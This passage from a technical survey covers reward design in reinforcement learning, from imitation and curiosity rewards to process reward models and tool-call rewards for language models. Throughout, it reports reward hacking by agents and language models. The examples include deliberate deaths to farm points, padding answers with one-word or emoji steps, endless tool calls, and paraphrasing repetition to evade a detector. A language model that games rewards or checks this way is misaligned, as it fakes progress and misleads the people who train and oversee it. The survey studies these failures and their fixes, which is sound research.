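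The second formula, log D, has the opposite bias. It works in the three-state example, where it makes the shortest route the best. But suppose the expert is a robot that hops for as long as possible. A robot that hops exactly like the expert receives −0.69 on every step, for a total of about −69 at γ = 0.99. If it instead throws itself to the ground, D might be only 0.01, but the episode ends after a single reward of −4.6, so the worse imitation earns the higher total.

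The third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training they are mostly negative because the classifier easily recognises an untrained agent. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

A bias that happens to suit the task can make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested the first formula on a simulated hopping robot with an untrained classifier that always gave a D of 0.5. The robot received the same positive reward for every action and learned nothing from the expert. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed a policy trained to copy the demonstrations directly. Staying upright is a large part of what the expert does in this task.

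### A learned value for the ending

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by no longer assuming that an ending is worth zero. They add the final state, marked as an ending, to both the expert's and the agent's recordings, and let the classifier score it like any other state. The agent then receives that reward as if it stayed in the final state forever.

In the three-state example, an agent that copies the expert perfectly now has a D of 0.5 in the final state too. It receives 0.69 on every step, including those after the goal, for a total of 69.3. Looping still earns 34.8, so finishing is better. If the expert robot never falls, the classifier learns to give the state after a fall a D close to zero. Falling then earns almost nothing under the first formula and brings a large penalty on every step from then on under the second, so hopping is better under both.

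The correction was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward and no learned value for endings, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. With the full method, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The full method also needed, on average, about a tenth as many interactions with the environment as earlier methods, but this came from reusing old experience rather than from the correction.

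The value of an ending can be calculated as the reward for staying in the final state forever, γr/(1 − γ), where r is the reward per step. In practice, using this formula directly was much less stable than letting the agent learn the value step by step.

*RAPID* (2025), which trains drones to fly by imitation, also treats final states explicitly. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes how robots with positive learned rewards avoid completing their task. It makes all rewards negative by subtracting the highest possible reward from the reward at every step. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) has the opposite problem. Its classifier usually identifies the simulated drivers as simulated and penalises them, so it adds an adjustable amount to every reward to encourage them to survive longer.

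Each of these shifts suits its task, because the robot's episodes end in success, while a simulated drive that ends early has presumably gone wrong. In a maze with both a goal and a pit, a shift in either direction could cause problems, but a learned value can distinguish the two endings. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses language models to search for the formula that turns D into a reward.

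### Curiosity and the unpredictable screen

Curiosity rewards encourage an agent to explore when the task rarely gives reward. The simplest kind depends on how often the agent has visited a state, for example 1 for the first visit, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. In large environments, where an agent may never see the same state twice, researchers often train a network to predict what will happen after each action and use its prediction error as the reward. The error shrinks as the network trains, so a loop through familiar places earns less reward on every lap.

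The reward from a loop doesn't fade in this way if the result is unpredictable. Suppose a maze contains a television, and the agent has a remote control that switches to a random image. The agent can't learn to predict the next image, so every press earns a high reward. This is a positive cycle one step long. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber identified the problem in 1991 and proposed rewarding reductions in prediction error instead of the error itself. Random images never become easier to predict, so they would earn nothing.

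Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried to avoid the problem by changing what the agent predicts. Their method, RND, uses a second network with fixed random weights. The agent's network has to predict the second network's output for the current image, and that output is always the same for a given image.

They compared RND with ordinary prediction error in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a maze of rooms and rarely scores. The agent with ordinary prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through, and this unpredictability kept producing reward, as the television did. This agent averaged 400 points, while the RND agent averaged 8,152.

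The RND agent also looped. Once it had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or moving between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest it did this because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so stay rare in its experience.

RND also fails if the television keeps showing images the agent has never seen, as *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found when it included the screen's pixels in the input. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent that explored by pursuing a fixed goal. The television lowered their success rates by much more similar amounts, about 11% for RND and 8% for the other agent. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls the problem open and returns to the idea of rewarding the agent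 for improving its predictions.

### Dying to start again

Researchers who use curiosity rewards also have to decide whether an agent's death should end the sum of rewards. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. They hid the ends of episodes from the agents because they were concerned about the same bias that affects imitation. In the Atari game Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score, so an agent with positive rewards can look curious when it is only surviving.

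When rewards after death still count, dying only returns the agent to the start of the game. The curious agents still avoided dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so returning there earned little curiosity reward. With one way of representing the screen, they scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although their training didn't use the points.

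The RND agents received both game points and novelty rewards. Burda and colleagues counted novelty rewards across deaths but points only within a single game. They argue that a player attempting a risky jump into a secret room should not treat death as the end of all discovery, since the player loses only the time needed to get back. But if points also counted across deaths, an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

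Suppose a key 50 steps from the start is worth 100 points. A treasure 300 steps past the key is worth another 100, and reaching it completes the game. After taking the key, the agent can die within five steps. The table gives the discounted value of each plan at γ = 0.999.

| When a new game's points count | Take the key and die | Take the key and the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95 | 166 |
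| Only after success | 95 | 561 |
| After success or death | 1,778 | 561 |

Restarting after success makes finishing more attractive, as it did in Knox and Stone's maze. Restarting after death as well creates a new loop worth three times as much as finishing. Novelty rewards carry less of this risk than points do, because the key becomes less novel each time the agent collects it but always earns 100 points.

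The RND agent estimates the future value of its two kinds of reward separately and adds the estimates. Burda and colleagues first trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with novelty rewards alone. The agents explored more rooms when the estimate included novelty rewards from after a death, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. With game points added, and counted only within each game, including later novelty still led agents to explore more rooms, but the difference was smaller and average scores were similar. Separate estimates also allowed separate discount factors. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for points greatly improved the score, but then raising it for novelty too lowered the score.

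Burda and colleagues present dying for points as a possible exploit, but agents have done it in practice. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents in the game Road Runner that die at a precise moment to repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more than on Level 2. The paper calls this a local optimum, since an agent that mastered Level 2 would do better. Because the player has several lives, the loop takes place within a single game, so preventing it would require ending the training episode at the first lost life rather than just ignoring later games.

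When an episode restarts after failure, an agent can gain by failing repeatedly if the route to failure earns more reward per step than the route to success. In Knox and Stone's maze with a pit, for example, trainers could make the route to failure less rewarding by punishing steps towards the pit.

A penalty for each failure can remove the advantage of failing on purpose. In the key and treasure example, dying earns 100 points every 55 steps and finishing earns 200 every 350, so an agent that maximises average reward would stop dying on purpose if the penalty for each death were more than about 69 points. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that higher penalties for resetting generally led to fewer resets. It also found that agents that could choose when to reset often earned as much per step as agents with fixed reset rules.

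### Taking the curiosity reward back

The theorem on shaping rewards suggests a more general remedy, which is to make the total curiosity reward the same whatever the agent does. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called PBIM. The agent receives its curiosity rewards as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting.

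For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns a curiosity reward of 1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step episode. Their discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A reward on the fourth step has a weight of 0.729, so the method subtracts 2.71/0.729, about 3.72, on that step. This brings the total to zero, as it would for any other behaviour. Watching the television therefore gains the agent nothing overall, but the early rewards can still lead it to places it would not otherwise find.

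Forbes and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as the curiosity reward for a step doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Novelty and prediction error meet this condition, but rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much influence the agent's future actions could have, generally don't.

Because every ordinary step earns a reward and the last step carries a large deduction, the agent may still learn at first to avoid ending the episode, even by reaching the goal. To prevent this, a second version subtracts the average curiosity reward from every step before the last, which keeps the expected final deduction close to zero.

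They tested both versions in a small grid where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The goal gave a reward of 1. In the hardest setting, the discount factor γ was 0.995, and each visit to a position earned 0.025 divided by the number of visits so far in that episode. A second visit therefore earned 0.0125, while reaching the goal one step later reduced its discounted reward by at most 0.005. The agent could gain by turning left and right on the spot until about its fifth visit to that position.

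*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extended the method so that it can take back each reward after a fixed delay instead of at the end of the episode. The table gives results for the hardest setting.

| Curiosity reward | Average steps per episode | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 635 | Did not learn the task |
| Unmodified | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
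| Taken back at the end | 635 | Did not learn the task |
| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Taken back after 10 steps, average subtracted | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| Taken back after 1 step | 35.7 | 5.86 million |

Of the methods that take the reward back, the first and third have the same guarantee. But an agent trained with one never learned the task, while an agent trained with the other came close to the fastest route.

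In a second test, the agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal. With unmodified RND rewards, it never learned to reach the goal. The environment was small enough for the agent to learn without a curiosity reward, and PBIM with the average subtracted did just as well. On a cliff 50 squares long, PBIM did better than no curiosity reward, but no method produced a consistently stable policy, and the agents usually fell off.

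*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PBIM never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge. PBIM's final deduction has to cancel the earlier rewards despite discounting, so it grows exponentially with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, the deduction after 1,000 steps is about 23,000 times the discounted total of those rewards. Taking each reward back after one step avoided this growth but still scored significantly less than unmodified RND. Behboudian and colleagues' method, which gradually reduces the extra reward to zero, did well at first but declined as the curiosity reward ran out.

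Their replacement, ADOPS, estimates the value of game points and curiosity rewards separately. It changes the curiosity reward only when that reward would make the agent prefer a worse action for the game over a good one. The agent can therefore keep receiving curiosity rewards, and their total can depend on what it does. The proof assumes accurate estimates of value, which a learner in a difficult game doesn't have at first, so Forbes and colleagues introduced the corrections gradually. This version scored significantly more than unmodified RND over 20 runs of each.

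Other researchers define the potential directly. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) proposes using prediction error as the potential, so an agent gains reward when it turns to the television and loses reward when it looks away, but earns nothing by continuing to watch. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) also rewards exploration with a difference in potential and proves that this leaves the best policy unchanged.

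That proof treats the potential as fixed. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that in current systems the reward often changes during training, as novelty fades and predictions improve. It is still an open question how quickly the reward can change without making learning unstable.

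## Language models paid for each step

A second model can also supply rewards by evaluating each step of an agent's work. Designers use this method mainly to train language models that reason in writing before they answer.

When an answer is treated as an episode, the state is the question and everything written so far, and the action is the next step of reasoning. The episode ends when the model finishes its answer. The model never returns to exactly the same state, because the text only gets longer, but Knox and Stone's definition of a positive circuit requires only a return to a similar state. A step that adds nothing to the solution leaves the model with the same problem to solve, and it can write another such step.

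### What the step scores measure

A process reward model estimates whether each step is correct, given the question and the steps before it. It learns from examples of steps labelled right or wrong. People can provide the labels, but in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated them automatically. They had a language model complete the solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This label shows only that a correct solution can still follow the step, so a step that adds nothing can easily be labelled correct.

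Process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used theirs to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each competition problem in the MATH dataset, which raised accuracy from 42.4% for a single answer to 62.6%. Training a model on the same scores is harder, because the model can then change what it writes to raise them.

The usual training objective adds up the step scores without discounting (γ = 1), often together with a reward for a correct final answer. Training also caps the length of the output. Cheng and colleagues used a cap of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the cap, this is the undiscounted episodic objective with a time limit, so adding any step with a positive score raises the total while there is room.

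Suppose one answer solves a problem in three useful steps that score 0.9 each, and another consists of ten empty steps that score 0.6 each. The step scores add up to 2.7 for the first answer and 6 for the second. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct final answer raises the first total only to 3.7. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5, which would raise the first total to 7.7, but three more empty steps would bring the second to 7.8.

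A model earns the highest total by solving the problem and then filling the remaining steps, like the agent at the junction that can see the clock. With room for 100 steps, it could solve the problem in three and fill the other 97, for a total of 65.9. The correct answer contributes only 5 of that, so a model that learns to use all 100 steps loses little reward by getting the problem wrong.

A discount factor below about 0.71 would make the three useful steps worth more than the ten empty ones. But a reward for a correct answer on the thirtieth step would then have a weight of less than 0.0001, so the model would have almost no incentive to get long problems right.

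A cap on tokens also favours very short steps. A useful 50-token step that scores 0.9 earns 0.018 per token, while a three-token step that scores only 0.2 earns 0.067. As with average reward, the best filler is the one that earns the most for its length.

### Single words and emoji

Gao and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems using both a score for each step and a reward for correct answers. Its solutions grew much longer and had many more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Establish formula", which scored 0.96. These steps name parts of a solution without carrying them out. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji and scored between about 0.1 and 0.2. The answer's total reward was 146.42, so it must have contained well over a hundred steps,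 since no step can score more than 1.

They also tested the scores directly by adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" to a correct solution, or by repeating a step from its middle. Both changes greatly increased the total. Subtracting a penalty for length or dividing the scores by the number of steps didn't reliably fix this. With either correction, a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough still scored higher than the original.

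They proposed two other corrections. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero, so no sequence of steps can have a positive total reward. With a threshold of 0.8, a useful step that scores 0.9 gets 0 and an empty step that scores 0.6 gets −0.2.

The other correction, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step earns only the reward for a correct answer. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_K, they add up to

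(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s_(K−2) − s_(K−1)) + s_(K−1) = s₁

The step rewards from any point onward add up to the score of the first step counted, however many steps follow. Training therefore reinforces each step according to its own score and whether the final answer is correct. This is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0 for the step scores and 1 for the answer.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts the next step's score from the current step's, whereas shaping subtracts the current potential from the next. This gives the model a small incentive to delay finishing. From any point in the solution, finishing at once earns only the reward for a correct answer, while writing one more step first also earns that step's score. The matching deduction falls on the previous step, which the model has already written. Clipping the scores before applying Delta removes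 the incentive, because no clipped score is above zero.

The table gives the results on MATH when the model always picks the most likely next token.

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

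The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training problems, because accuracy fell sharply later. Clip and Delta prevented this collapse, but even together they raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over the answer reward alone. The combination did better than the answer reward in five of six models, by less than a point each time. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists Clip and Delta among the remedies for repetition.

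### Judging an answer by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to summing step scores. When researchers use these scores to choose among finished answers, they typically rank each answer by its lowest score, since one wrong step can ruin a solution. Cheng and colleagues use the same rule in training. Each step up to and including the worst one gets a value equal to the lowest score in the answer, and later steps get zero.

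To avoid rewriting the training code, they multiply each score rᵢ by a weight and then add up the results as usual:

weight of step i = e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

Lower scores get larger weights, and with T = 0.1 the lowest score dominates. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.201. The weights add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average and can't exceed the highest score, however long the answer is.

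The table applies each rule to three possible answers, leaving out the reward for a correct final answer. "Worst step" uses the exact minimum.

| Rule | Three useful steps at 0.9 | Ten empty steps at 0.6 | Ten empty steps at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Worst step | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.98 |

None of these rules can identify an empty step that the process reward model rates highly. But the maximum advantage of such steps over useful ones falls from 7.1 to 0.08, so even a modest reward for a correct answer outweighs it.

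With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, even when the model also received a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

With the worst-step rule, the best version trained on step scores alone reached 49.3. A model trained only on whether its answers were correct reached 48.3, and needed about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. Combining the worst-step rule with correct answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3. Nearly all of that improvement came from one contest, AMC23, where the combined model scored 82.5% and the others each scored 60%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

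Summing the step scores taught the model to plan without solving. In one example, it had to add three trigonometric fractions. It wrote seven steps about which identities to use and how to combine the results, but never calculated anything. Planning steps scored well, while an attempt at the calculation could go wrong and score badly. The model kept earning reward without getting closer to an answer, though no step repeated an earlier one.

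The worst-step rule has the opposite weakness. Another step can lower the minimum score but can't raise it, so a short, harmless answer is safe. When trained on step scores alone, the model eventually began answering problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, which happened at training step 270 in the main run. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment without a reward for correct answers. They attribute it to a process reward model that scores each step without information about whether another will follow.

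The model also has some control over what counts as a step, because the training code starts a new step at every blank line. When one version of the algorithm penalised answers with more steps, the model stopped leaving blank lines and wrote the whole solution as a single step.

### Paying for verified progress

A designer can check whether a step has moved the task forward instead of scoring how good it looks. *ViStep-RL* does this for agents that look through a series of images. In one task, the agent reads the text on each image and later has to identify the image that contained a certain word. Each image and its text disappear from the agent's input when the agent moves to the next image, so it has to save what it will need and retrieve it later.

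A program hidden from the agent keeps a graph of subgoals, such as reading the text, saving it with its source and giving the answer. It counts a subgoal as verified only if the evidence supports it and every subgoal it depends on is verified. Progress is the share of subgoals verified so far, with partial credit for retrieving some of the necessary records. The reward for an action is the change in progress, minus a penalty for any error. The penalty equals the average share of one subgoal.

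If the agent corrupts a saved record, it loses the credit for that record and for every subgoal that relied on it. If it restores the record, it gets the same amount back. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the final progress minus the penalties. The agent reaches the maximum total of 1 only if it completes every subgoal without an error.

Let F(x, y) be the reward for going from progress x to progress y. The paper proves that the rewards around every closed loop add up to zero if and only if F has the general form F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x) for some function h.

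If F is such a difference, the gains and losses of h cancel around any loop, as potentials do in undiscounted shaping.

Suppose instead that the rewards around every loop add up to zero, and let h(x) = F(0, x) be the reward for going from no progress to x.

1. Going from 0 to x and back is a loop, so h(x) + F(x, 0) = 0. The return trip therefore earns F(x, 0) = −h(x).
2. Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 is also a loop, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0.
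3. Rearranging gives F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x).

This is the undiscounted form of Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping reward, with a potential that depends only on progress. *ViStep-RL* uses the simplest choice, h(x) = x.

Rewarding changes in progress also limits the effect of a faulty verifier. Suppose the measured progress is wrong by up to 0.05 at every step of a 32-step episode. The total change in progress can then be wrong by at most 0.1, because the errors between the first and last measurements cancel. If the agent instead received its current progress as a reward at every step, the errors could add up to 1.6.

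### Holding evidence without answering

An agent can earn more by never answering than by completing the task when its reward at every step equals its current progress. *ViStep-RL* calls this reward cumulative.

Suppose a task has five equal subgoals, the last of which is the answer, and an episode lasts 32 steps. At each step, the agent receives a reward equal to its progress so far. One agent verifies the first four subgoals immediately but never answers. Its progress is 0.8 throughout, so its total reward is 32 × 0.8 = 25.6. Another agent makes steady progress and finishes on the last step. Its progress rises from 1/32 to 1, so its total reward is 16.5. If the designer rewards only changes in progress, the first agent receives a total of 0.8 and the second receives 1.

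In general, let α be the answer's share of the progress and T the number of steps. The agent that holds its evidence earns T(1 − α), and the one that finishes steadily earns (T + 1)/2. Holding earns more when α is below one half and T exceeds 1/(1 − 2α). In this example, that threshold is less than two steps.

The comparison doesn't prove that never answering is the best policy. The agent with four verified subgoals could also answer, and its total would then depend on whether answering ends the episode. If the rewards continue until step 32, answering on the second step brings the total to 31.8. If answering ends the episode, answering on the second step earns only 1.8, because the agent loses the later rewards, as at the junction. It then does best to wait until the last step, for a total of 25.8.

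*ViStep-RL* weights each action by its own reward instead of adding up everything that follows, so training did not use these totals directly, but the weights have the same fault. If the reward is the change in progress, an action that leaves progress unchanged and causes no error has a weight of zero. Under the cumulative reward, the same action has a positive weight once any progress has been made, so training can reinforce actions that do nothing useful.

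In the experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters completed every subgoal in 25.8% of 500 test episodes when trained on changes in progress, and in 22.6% when trained on the cumulative reward. The 95% interval for this 3.2-point gain is 1.0 to 5.6 points. On another 200 episodes, the rates were 15.5% and 12.0%. With no progress reward, the model completed 23.8% of the 500 episodes, slightly more than with the cumulative reward.

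These figures measure task completion, not how often agents looped or had evidence but didn't answer. They fit the paper's explanation, but an agent can also fail for other reasons, such as misreading an image.

### Tool calls that earn reward

Language models increasingly work as agents that search the web, run code or use other tools over many turns. Designers often reward individual turns, because a single reward at the end does little to show which turns helped.

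In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a model to edit film trailers. One version learned only from the quality of the finished edit. Another also learned from a score that a language model judge gave each turn. The table gives averages over the 81 test tasks, each run four times.

| Reward during training | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off by a limit | Task score |
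|---|---|---|---|
| Finished edit only | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Edit and turn scores | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Edit and turn scores, with turn scores phased out | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight on the turn scores, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of turns before delivering anything. Late in training, its turn scores kept rising while the quality of its edits fell. Phasing out the turn scores between updates 20 and 30 of 50 prevented most of this and gave the best results overall. The turn scores were therefore useful early in training, especially on the longest type of task, where even a fixed weight improved the final result.

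Zhao and colleagues compare each turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn, and use the result for that turn alone, so a longer run doesn't build up a larger total as it does in the summing problem. They suggest that the scores encouraged good habits, such as inspecting the footage, which the model then overdid. A judge that rates another careful look at the footage above a decision to finish would have this effect. The model would then resemble the short-sighted agent at the junction, which loops because the nearest reward is on the loop.

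Several other projects in 2026 encountered or tried to prevent similar behaviour:

- *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a reward for any tool call, whether or not it helped. The model made very many calls, and many were redundant.
- *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a judge that looks for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program. An agent can satisfy it by running the same test several times. The paper adds penalties for consecutive repeats and commands that do nothing, and gives no reward for avoiding them, so the agent can't collect reward from the new rule either.
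- *PiCA* (2026) rewards individual searches and warns that simply adding up these rewards may lead agents to exploit them. It adds a penalty for steps.
- *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) trains agents to operate apps. It warns that rewarding actions which work but achieve nothing can trap an agent, and in successful runs it rewards only the steps that reach a milestone.

A bonus given once per run encourages the first tool call but doesn't grow with each repeat. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) gave such a bonus to runs that used a tool successfully and reached the right answer. The share of runs with at least one tool call rose from about 20% to 100%.

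### Repetition that costs nothing

An agent may also repeat itself when the repeats earn no reward. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions with tools. In one version, the reward for a run depended on the share of necessary tool calls the model made. Extra calls didn't lower the reward, and the model could earn it without answering the question.

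The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the model made 18.33. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and 97% of runs used up the budget without an answer. Once the model had made every necessary call, further calls added no reward, so the cycle's total was zero. In that case, Bertsekas and Yu's single-state agent does equally well by staying or leaving. Before the model had made every necessary call, an extra call could raise the reward but not lower it, which encouraged a model uncertain about what it had missed to keep going.

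Dariani and colleagues removed the problem by also counting how many of the model's calls were necessary. The model then made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question and always finished. Because the extra calls had not been penalized before, the new rule only had to add some penalty for them. If each call had earned a reward, the penalty would have had to be larger than that reward.

Rewarding only the final answer also fails to discourage needless calls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that search agents trained without rewards for efficiency make many nearly identical searches without improving their accuracy. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalizes each call that a judge considers unnecessary. It gives no bonus for necessary calls, because a bonus could encourage the model to make more of them.

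Cheng and colleagues also found unpenalized repetition in written answers. In one run that used the worst-step rule, some long, highly repetitive answers ended with the right result, so the checker marked them correct. Training reinforced the whole answer, including the repetition, and the model collapsed within five updates. Marking such answers wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the test for repetition couldn't detect.
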